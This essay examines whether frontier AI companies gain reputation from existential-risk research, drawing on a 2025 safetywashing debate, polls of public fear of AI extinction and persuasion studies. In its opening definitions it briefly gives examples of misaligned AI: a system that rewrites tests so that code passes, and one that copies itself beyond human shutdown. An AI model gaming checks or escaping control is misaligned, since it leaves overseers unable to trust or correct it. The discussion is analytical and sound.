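# Reputation and existential-risk research in AI: who is persuaded, and who gains

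## What is the claim about x-risk research and reputation?

The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also pay people to study how those models could do harm. Some of this research deals with harms that already happen, such as fraud, leaks of private data, biased decisions and chatbots that give a child dangerous advice. Some deals with existential risk, the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will permanently escape human control or kill everyone, which has never happened. Both kinds of research can improve a company's reputation, but people in the field disagree about how much existential-risk research improves it, and with whom. Some of them care about the answer because they joined one of these companies to help prevent a catastrophe and don't want to become part of its advertising.

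### The terms

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. For example, it would be an existential catastrophe if a company let an AI system run its computers, and the system copied itself to machines that nobody could switch off and kept pursuing an aim incompatible with human survival. A wave of fraud using cloned voices would not qualify, no matter how many people lost their savings.

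X-risk research is technical or policy research done mainly to reduce this risk. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers intend. A programmer who asks an AI to repair a program so that it passes its tests wants a working program. An aligned system tries to repair it, while a misaligned one might rewrite the tests. If the program is small, the programmer can check which happened. Much x-risk research is about how to tell whether AI systems are doing what was intended once they do work that people can't check.

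Other safety work addresses present or near-term harms in areas such as child safety, bias, privacy, fraud and offensive output. For example, it might test whether a hiring tool marks down women's applications. The distinction depends on which harm the work is mainly meant to prevent, and many techniques are used in both kinds of work.

Safetywashing means presenting or publicising work as a contribution to safety in order to look more responsible than one is. A company would be safetywashing if it stopped its chatbot from swearing because customers complained, then announced the change as a step towards safe superintelligence. The word copies "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about x-risk write. He thought the practice would be easier to notice once it had a name.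 Alignment was attracting more money and attention every year, and he expected more people to exaggerate how alignment-friendly their projects were. His example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every piece of software with a programming interface, and that called this the safest path to general intelligence.

He probably did not coin the word "safetywashing". He had searched for it before writing and found little, but a reader who worked on AI ethics in 2018 remembered hearing it often then, mostly on Twitter. If that memory is right, people in AI ethics were complaining about safetywashing some years before people worried about extinction took up the term.

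Greenwashing is easier to prove than safetywashing, because an inspector can measure a factory's emissions but there is no agreed measure of whether a research programme makes future AI safer. A reader of *Beware safety washing*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this difficulty and also disputed one of the post's examples, companies that use "safety" to mean AI that is unbiased and not hateful. The reader argued that anyone who wants AI to be harmless in future has good reason to make it harmless now. So it would be a mistake to treat other safety work as safetywashing by definition. Safetywashing also doesn't require a lie. Some writers on these forums apply the word to sincere researchers whose choice of problems, or whose errors, tend to suit their employer.

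Outsiders need a way to tell sincere claims about reducing x-risk from insincere ones. In the top-rated comment under Scholl's post, Dan H recommended "X-Risk Sheets", a questionnaire for researchers to include in any paper that they say reduces x-risk. The questionnaire makes vague claims harder to get away with, but an insincere author can fill it in in an afternoon. Costly signals, which are acts that an insincere actor would find too expensive, are stronger evidence of sincerity. For example, the maker of a bad washing machine can easily print "reliable" on the box, but would go broke honouring a ten-year guarantee. Similarly, an AI company gives stronger evidence by holding back a profitable model after a failed safety test than by posting a pledge on its website. But even an expensive act is not evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would get back more than it spends, because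 that company would do it too.

### The exchange of January 2025

The claim about reputation comes from a short exchange between two readers of a post about careers. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, published on LessWrong in January 2025, explained a researcher's decision to join a frontier company's safety team. The reasons for joining were access to unreleased models and large amounts of computing power, a short path from a finding to the systems it concerns, strong colleagues, high pay and prestige. The post also gave reasons against joining. Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, can contradict the companies in public, and staff inside have less freedom to choose their problems. Many more people want these jobs than the companies have room for, and colleagues and share options may change a newcomer's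 views without the newcomer noticing.

The author doubted that a new employee could do much to change a company's priorities. Many safety-minded staff, some very senior, had left OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence in its leadership. But employees do have some power, and the author credited their support with keeping Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive after the board tried to remove him in 2023.

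The author placed safetywashing well down the list of reasons against working at an AI company. In safetywashing, a company exploits a researcher's work for publicity when the work does nothing for safety or even does more to make the models powerful. The danger depends heavily on the job, and the company may move a researcher from a project without this problem to one that has it. The author thought such a change impossible to predict and hard to notice while it is happening. One reader complained that safetywashing was one of the two most significant reasons to stay away, and that the author had raised it too late and given it too little space.

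Another reader, a researcher at a frontier company, agreed that safetywashing is a problem but thought that people working on x-risk could relax about it. Alignment work aimed at x-risk is a far more expensive way to win over the audiences that matter, "per unit of goodwill", than other things a company could do, because x-risk is "weird and unrelatable" to people who do not already take it very seriously. Goodwill here means an audience's favourable opinion, valued for what that audience can do for the company. The commenter thought that people who do other safety work, or who study how to share out the economic benefits of AI, should worry more.

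The second commenter agreed that x-risk may be weird but accepted little else in the first comment, replying that x-risk has influence among people who matter. They added that the wider circle around LessWrong has some influence too, and includes good machine-learning talent that companies would like to recruit. They therefore found it easy to see how Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI might benefit from appearing to care about and work on x-risk. A footnote to OpenAI's name added "until recently", presumably referring to the 2024 departures.

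The whole exchange is five sentences long, and neither commenter gave evidence. The first never said which audiences matter. The natural candidates are customers, voters, journalists and legislators. If the first commenter meant them, the two could agree on every fact about public opinion and still disagree, because the second was thinking about recruits.

### The premises, and what follows from them

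Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. General audiences are little moved by x-risk.
2. Other safety work moves them more for the same money.
3. The people whom x-risk research does impress are few.
4. Those few matter a great deal to a frontier company.

The opening comment relies on the first three claims, although it only implies that few people are impressed. The fourth claim is the reply, and all four could be true together.

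People draw two conclusions from the opening comment. The first is that a company wanting only publicity would not choose x-risk research. The second is that a researcher who does x-risk research is unlikely to be serving as publicity.

The conclusion about companies follows fairly well if publicity means the good opinion of the general public. The reply limits it to that case. If a small group of researchers decides where to work partly by looking at a company's x-risk research, the company can fund that research as a recruiting expense without thinking about the public. X-risk research is expensive and hardly anyone applauds it, which makes it a poor advertisement to the public, but the same features would make it a costly signal to someone who knows the field. The signal works only while faking it isn't worth the expense, and the more valuable the recruits are, the more reason an insincere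 company has to fund the research too.

The conclusion about individuals is shakier, even if one grants everything before it. Companies do things for mixed reasons. Suppose a company funds an alignment team because its founders sincerely fear their own product. Once the research exists, the publicity department can use it even though it did not choose it, and publicizing it takes only a blog post. So even if no company would fund this research for publicity, a company may still be using it for publicity, and the warning in the career post was about being used.

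*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether to take jobs at these companies, argues that frontier companies select strongly against research that does not help them build superintelligence. It says that even tests for dangerous abilities can become targets that engineers pursue to make a model more marketable. A researcher in that position would be serving the company's purposes rather than safety, even if they never appeared in an advertisement. The post counts this as part of safetywashing, but the comment about goodwill answers only the part that concerns publicity.

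### What would settle each premise

Opinion polls can partly show whether x-risk moves general audiences, though the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. A person may tell a pollster that AI could end humanity and then not think about it again for a year, so it also matters how salient the issue is, meaning how high it ranks among the problems people consider important. The premise that x-risk does not move general audiences would gain support if x-risk had low salience and if hearing the arguments for it had little lasting effect on people's views. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who made a point of writing "existential risk" where others wrote "AI safety", would expect the premise to be false. He regards AI existential safety as a cause that people can broadly understand and agree with, without belonging to any niche community.

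Even if the public were frightened, that would not quite refute the premise, since people can fear extinction without being grateful to the company that mentions it. Some may conclude that the company should stop. The most direct test would be to show people a company's x-risk research and ask what they then think of the company. Public opinion about AI shifted in September 2026, so the commenter could have been right in January 2025 and be wrong now.

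Testing the claim that other safety work moves people more for the same money requires a direct comparison. Experimenters would randomly assign people to see messages about extinction, children, jobs or fraud, and measure which message changes opinions most. If the extinction message did as well as the rest, that would cast doubt on the premise that other safety work is more persuasive. The comparison also needs companies' spending figures, because announcing child safety work is cheap, but protecting children on a service with hundreds of millions of users may not be, and a small team's alignment paper might cost less.

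Whether few people are impressed by x-risk research depends on which group is counted. A thousand admirers would be a tiny part of an electorate but a large number among the people able to train a frontier model. Surveys of machine-learning researchers, company staff and officials would therefore be better evidence than polls of the public. The premise that few are impressed would hold up if approval hardly reached beyond the forums where the exchange took place, and it would fail if large parts of those professions shared that approval.

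Whether the few matter a great deal depends on what they do. Evidence that they matter would include engineers who turn down better pay to join a company because of its x-risk research, staff who leave when the company cuts that research, or legislators who act on the advice of people who respect it. Recruits who would have come anyway would be evidence against. One reader of *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* suspected that the main attractions of a frontier company are money and status. If that is true of most applicants, the reply is much weaker. Safety teams would be a poor test because they already have more applicants than openings. Engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety would be a better one.

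The reply also leaves open whether recruits can tell real research from the appearance of it. The second commenter wrote about the benefits of *appearing* to care. If a pledge and a well-designed web page impress talented engineers as much as years of alignment work do, a cynical company will settle for the pledge and the web page, and the conclusion about companies still holds, though for a reason the first commenter did not give. If engineers read the papers and talk to the authors, the company has to fund the research to impress them.

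Individual researchers can check this more directly by looking at what companies publicise. If x-risk papers regularly appear in a company's advertisements, recruiting pages and evidence to legislators, then the people who wrote them are serving as publicity, however much the company spends for the goodwill it gains.

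## How many people think AI could end humanity, and how much does it matter to them?

Pollsters began asking Americans about AI and extinction in 2023, but the commenter who called x-risk "weird and unrelatable" in January 2025 cited no polls. Depending on the question, between a quarter and three quarters of respondents have given an answer that a newspaper could report as fear of extinction. Much of that range comes from the wording, and only some from people changing their minds.

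### The polls from 2023 to October 2026

In spring 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that prominent AI researchers and executives signed. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 2 and 3 June Rethink Priorities, a think tank, showed the statement to 2,407 American adults from an online panel and adjusted the answers to match the population. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

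The same people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 15%, higher than the 5–10% that Rethink Priorities cited as the median among AI researchers. But the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% said there was no chance.

People who disagreed with the CAIS statement most often said that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of them mentioned this reason, and only 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Since 26% of adults disagreed with the statement, that 23% is about 6% of all adults.

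In August 2023, the polling company YouGov asked registered voters whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. According to *Poll* (2023), a report by the radio station WIOD, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said it could.

YouGov also repeatedly asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In the survey closest to the January 2025 exchange, of 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024, 36% were very or somewhat concerned, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs. The figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in a survey of 1,112 adults at the end of June. YouGov found that only 16% were "very" concerned in the June survey.

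Two surveys in autumn 2025 produced higher numbers. In October, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay. 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults. Half of them thought it very likely that such AI would do significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. That result is less relevant to extinction than it seems, since "significant harm" could be far milder than extinction and the question assumed that the safeguards were missing.

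In March 2026 YouGov asked again about the end of the human race, this time from "a technology" rather than from AI, and 41% were concerned. The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that survey, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, according to the magazine's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

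In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared new answers to a survey question with those from 2023. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

The remaining polls followed a week of heavy news coverage that began on 8 September, when a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning. From 13 to 15 September, Public First asked 2,064 adults, on behalf of Politico, how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk: 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate (Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% thought the risk very small or non-existent (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm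 humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that most wanted companies to slow down rather than stop.

The highest figure of the autumn came on 30 September, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, while a quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In October, the AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press, published results showing that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control.

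### Why the figures differ

Sorted by size instead of date, the results follow the wording much more closely than they follow the calendar.

| What a respondent had to say | When | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten human existence | August 2023 | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans | WIOD |
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
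| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | September 2026 | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | June 2023 | 59% | Rethink Priorities |
| Somewhat or very likely that AI destroys humanity | October 2025 | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |
| Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | 27% | The Argument |

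Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in ten would agree that AI could someday threaten humanity. She would probably sign the Center for AI Safety's statement, since a 10% chance of everyone dying is worth a good deal of effort to reduce. She might well call herself concerned, or call the risk moderate, but she wouldn't say that extinction was likely. Her answers to these polls could therefore support opposing headlines, even though her view stayed the same.

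It is especially easy to agree that something "could" happen. In 2023, about three quarters of voters accepted that AI could someday be a threat, and in September 2026, 73% of adults were concerned that it could be one. The second result is stronger because being concerned goes further than believing something is possible. Still, it was not necessarily a product of that month's news, since a milder question had drawn a similar response three years earlier.

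Even polls that ask whether the outcome is "likely" get inconsistent results. In October 2025, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and eight months later 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Worry is unlikely to have halved in that time, because most other measures showed people growing more pessimistic about AI. The Argument surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, but that probably explains little of the gap. People may take "destroy humanity" to mean something less than the death of everyone, such as wrecking society or ruining what makes people human.

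Rethink Priorities also got very different answers from two polls seven weeks apart. In April 2023 it asked 2,444 adults how likely extinction was within 10 and 50 years, offered verbal answers, and estimated that 66% thought it "not at all likely". The second poll asked for a percentage by 2100, and half the public gave 15% or more. The more distant date must explain part of the difference. The format probably explains the rest, because people with no settled view who have to name a number between 0 and 100 will often name one well above zero. Rethink Priorities warned that answers could be very susceptible to how pollsters ask the question. Most people have probably never worked out a probability of human extinction, so these polls partly record opinions that people form while answering.

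Politico's scale has a similar weakness. "Moderate" is an easy choice for someone who isn't sure, and 26% of respondents chose it. Even without them, 37% saw a significant risk or thought the outcome almost certain.

### What has changed since 2023

Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots and that comparable data over long periods is rare. YouGov's repeated question is the best available on extinction. The figure was 36% in December 2024, 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025. Each sample has a margin of error of about 4 points, so two samples can differ by nearly 6 points by chance, and the 6-point rise between March and June is only just large enough to take seriously.

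The change among liberals is much more convincing. If each YouGov sample contained about 300 liberals, chance might move their figure by about 11 points, but it moved by 19. Concern among conservatives didn't change, so the two sides now disagree on a subject they agreed on in 2023. Other polls from 2026 found a similar divide, though they grouped people by party or vote instead of ideology. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. In AP-NORC's poll, about three quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with only about half of Republicans. Still, most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and Landymore noted that the "almost certain" group split evenly between the two camps.

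The YouGov figures also suggest that concern was at a low point in December 2024. In 2023 both liberals and conservatives were above 40%, so the national figure must have been higher than 36% unless moderates were unusually unconcerned. General concern about AI fell and recovered similarly. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup's question doesn't mention extinction, but if concern about extinction followed a similar course, the commenter was writing around the time it was lowest.

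The polls of September 2026 don't establish that the month's news increased belief that AI could end humanity, though newspapers treated them as a surge and SmarterArticles wrote that belief "rose on cue". A fair test would put the same question about extinction to similar samples before and after 8 September, but Politico, CBS News and Quinnipiac each used their own wording. YouGov's comparison can't settle it either, because it seems to have come out while the company's latest weekly poll was still that of 28–31 August. If so, the rise among liberals mostly predates the news.

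Answers to the general questions that can be compared hardly changed. Quinnipiac found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. AP-NORC found in October that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, almost the same as the 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, from a survey of 17–23 February 2026. This comparison is rough because Pew's respondents could also answer "not sure", and 16% did.

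Fear of extinction specifically may still have jumped. YouGov found 16% very concerned in June 2025, and Quinnipiac found 38% in September 2026. Quinnipiac's softer wording can explain some of that gap, but I would be surprised if it explained all of it.

### How high AI ranks among people's problems

The figures so far measure belief and concern, not how much the issue is on people's minds. In a June 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement on extinction, but an estimated 68% said that in daily life they worried "only a little bit" or less about the negative effects of AI.

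The best evidence from outside the United States on how people rank AI against other problems comes from a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to talk to the public about AI. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reported that respondents ranked AI below unemployment, war, mental health and climate change in importance. Yet in various polls around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that very few people had ever searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after well-publicised warnings. These findings suit their argument that campaigners should talk about other harms, but American polls show much the same pattern.

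AI ranks low even among possible causes of human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three likely causes, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

The most useful single measurement comes from The Argument, which asked the same voters how likely they thought extinction by AI was and which issues mattered most to them. In its survey of May and June 2026, 27% thought extinction by AI was likely, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, only about 2% did both. The other 4% who named AI were presumably thinking of jobs or something else, or feared extinction without thinking it likely.

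People may sincerely expect AI to cause a catastrophe and still vote on the price of food, for ordinary reasons. One is that the threat can feel distant. In a survey of 1,099 adults that ended on 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, while only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Another reason is helplessness. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press in October 2026 that his main concern was losing his job. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

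Some of the evidence that AI is a low priority for the public is weak. SmarterArticles notes that AI was not among the 16 national problems in Gallup's March 2026 poll on worry. But respondents couldn't choose a problem that wasn't listed, so the omission reflects Gallup's choice of topics more than the public's priorities. AP-NORC's finding that 8 in 10 people want the government to keep AI under human control may instead overstate the issue's priority. Respondents could call as many goals important as they liked, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The finding shows broad approval of the goal, but not what people would give up for it.

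In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, eight weeks after the September warnings, voters were most concerned about the economy, according to NBC's exit polls (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*). AI mattered to them too, through data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue, and that big majorities opposed having one in their community. In Ohio, opponents of local data centres voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate seat (CBS News, 2026). These results show that AI can quickly become a voting issue when it involves building something near voters. They don't show how many voters were thinking about extinction, since people can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills.

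Protests have stayed small. An essay by SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta on 28 February 2026. PauseAI, one of the two groups behind the march, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The essay uses this turnout to argue that the public did nothing after the warnings of September, but the march was more than six months before them. The only evidence from the weeks after the warnings is an Associated Press photograph, published in October, whose caption describes "a small group" outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. Low turnout is consistent with people giving the issue little thought, but it may also reflect how few organisers there are and how many people share Theusch's view that nothing they do will make a difference.

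### Was x-risk weird in January 2025, and is it now?

If "weird" means that people find the idea absurd, the commenter was already too pessimistic in January 2025. Most Americans had endorsed the statement on extinction in 2023, and only a small minority had rejected the idea outright. In December 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall, which would be surprising if the fear came only from films. The main evidence for the commenter is that 66% called extinction "not at all likely" in April 2023, and that only a minority of the public, though a large one, was concerned at the end of 2024.

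By autumn 2026, only 22% of respondents to a Politico poll said the risk of AI ending humanity was very small or non-existent. A company that mentions extinction is now raising a risk that most of its customers say concerns them.

"Unrelatable" has proved more accurate. In June 2025 the public in five countries ranked AI below more familiar problems, and a year later almost none of the American voters who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue. There is less evidence since September 2026, because the exit polls asked about data centres and the economy, and nobody seems to have repeated The Argument's comparison. The main figure to track in a repeat would be the 2% who both expected extinction and put AI near the top of their list. That share could double or triple without making much difference to an election, and most of the ordinary voters whose gratitude a company might want would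 still be thinking about other issues.

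## What happens when people hear the arguments?

Most of the people in those polls had probably never heard anyone argue at length that AI could cause extinction. If general audiences are little moved by x-risk, hearing the case for it should not change their views much. Since 2023 several researchers have tested this, usually by asking people how likely an AI catastrophe is before and after giving them an argument, an article or a talk.

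### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 survey that its organisers called "small and scrappy". They had been collecting arguments for AI risk on a public wiki and wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade ordinary Americans. About 570 people took part. Each estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered", read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

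Three of the eleven arguments were about normal human processes getting out of control, for example because AI gives people catastrophic tools or speeds events up. Another three were about dangerous new agents, such as AI systems that amount to a second intelligent species. The rest included an appeal to expert opinion and the point that AI systems are black boxes. One was a decoy, headed as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its text was only about how AI might contribute to music production.

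The survey had four rounds, one with 500 people and three much smaller ones. In the first round, counterarguments appeared under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about once in 80 tries, so the fall is probably real even though the group was small. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, in the second and fourth rounds, estimates rose overall.

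It is less clear why the estimates fell. Participants often lowered them after calling the argument fairly compelling, which confused the organisers. But someone can find an argument good and the objection to it better, especially if the objection comes last and nobody answers it. One reader of the post suggested adding a response to each counterargument, which might cancel the effect or reverse it.

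The arguments had a very small effect when presented without counterarguments. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. Estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, and the real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. If 100 of the 500 people moved up and 75 moved down, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen.

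The decoy, a text about music, makes even that small rise hard to interpret. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts, and it raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did. Some people may reasonably have meant that it was a compelling argument about music. Only about 45 people can have read each argument, so the rankings are unreliable.

The answer format also affected people's estimates, and could affect them more than the argument did. Participants typed into a text box, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People using the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice without remembering it. People using the buttons gave substantially lower estimates from the start. The organisers thought that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer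 seem acceptable.

Some answers made little sense in any format. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, explaining that most people feel AI is heading in a good direction. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post about a survey of 300 Americans, also reports that some participants did not take every question seriously and some contradicted themselves.

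The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising estimates, although campaigners rely on it constantly. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. As a reader of the post noticed, someone who had guessed 20% would take this as a reason to lower their estimate. Campaigners can probably still cite experts, but it is a mistake to quote the experts' number to people whose own guesses are higher.

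### The Harvard event

A much longer presentation of the case produced a larger change. On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees could fill in the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and 89 people completed it both times.

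In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 89 people estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment by choosing one of seven ranges. The mean estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people chose the same range both times. The reported median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint, and the median moved up one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%".

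The people who changed their minds were mostly those who had heard little about the subject before.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

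Before the talk, estimates did not depend on how much people had heard. Afterwards, people who had heard less gave higher estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts gave more weight to the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. This explanation is speculative, since only two experts changed their estimates. The categories are also rough, because people rated their own familiarity, and only after the talk.

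This audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title is a prediction that everyone will die, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question about the risk gave a median of 5%, a tenth of this audience's initial estimate. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left unpersuaded, the results overstate how persuasive the speaker was. The speaker was also a co-author of the paper.

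The study also had no control group of similar people who answered the questions twice without hearing the case in between, such as the audience of a Harvard talk on another subject. It can therefore show how much answers changed and among whom, but not how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people answer differently the second time for no reason, as those using the slider did. But such changes should go in both directions about equally, and at Harvard 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down. A wish to please the organisers or fit in with the room is harder to rule out, because it would push everyone the same way, and the survey's anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it.

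Earlier before-and-after studies had the same weakness. *Paper summary* (2023) describes research by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks. She showed 500 Americans and Dutch people news articles or videos about AI and extinction, and their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles. She also asked people to list likely causes of extinction, and on average 40% of them ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. This second result is weak because people who have just read or watched something about AI and extinction will have AI in mind. The scoring also counted people who ranked AI lower afterwards as unaffected, so random changes could only raise the total.

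*AI x-risk in the news*, a follow-up to that research, reported that an item from *The Economist* raised median concern by more than 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. This is a much larger increase than AI Impacts' arguments produced, and *AI x-risk in the news* suggests that people's trust in the source may be the reason. But answers about concern are easier to change than answers about probability, since a person can become more worried about a risk without thinking it more likely.

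Two other results deserve little weight. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, gave 100 Americans one of four texts, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family, he used no control text, and the answers offered three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less". Samin (2025), in *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, described a chatbot that argues for x-risk and asks users to rate its reply from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". Only 24 people had left a rating, and the median was 5 on what seems to be a ten-point scale. Its makers admitted in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* that people who leave a rating may not be typical.

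### Randomised experiments

A randomised experiment solves most of these problems, because chance decides who sees the x-risk material. If the people who saw it answer differently from those who did not, the material is very likely the cause. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential threat, other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

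The x-risk headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They also concede that their question about capability may mix how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be.

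This is the best evidence that x-risk messages can change the views of people who did not seek them out, but it also suggests that the change is small. The headlines were brief and gave little reasoning, so a fuller argument might have a larger effect. The control group read nothing about AI, so part of the effect may come simply from thinking about AI for a minute.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller experiment on the people the reply to the original comment referred to. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Each rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The texts were an essay on alignment by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an older warning by Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies;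 a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and, for comparison, a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction.

Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and all four texts produced similar results. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed anything short of a large effect. Still, his results make it unlikely that a five-minute reading converts many AI researchers. One participant dismissed the text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to predictions that simply extend a line on a graph.

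Field's experts also complicate the Harvard finding that newcomers' views change most. Few of them had read much about x-risk, and 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would all have reason to protect themselves and gain resources. Experts who knew such concepts worried more, and Field suggests that scepticism comes partly from unfamiliarity. If so, teaching them the arguments should have made more difference than it did, though a five-minute text is a weak test of what a longer education would do. Alternatively, people who find the risk implausible may not bother to read about it.

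### Why people reject the extinction statement

In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement, and 31% disagreed with it. The main objection that the arguments would have to overcome was that other problems matter more. Among those who disagreed, younger people raised this objection more often than older people, by 43% to 28%. AI was not yet a threat according to 22%, including 8% who also said that other problems came first. Slightly more than 22% said that AI would not cause extinction.

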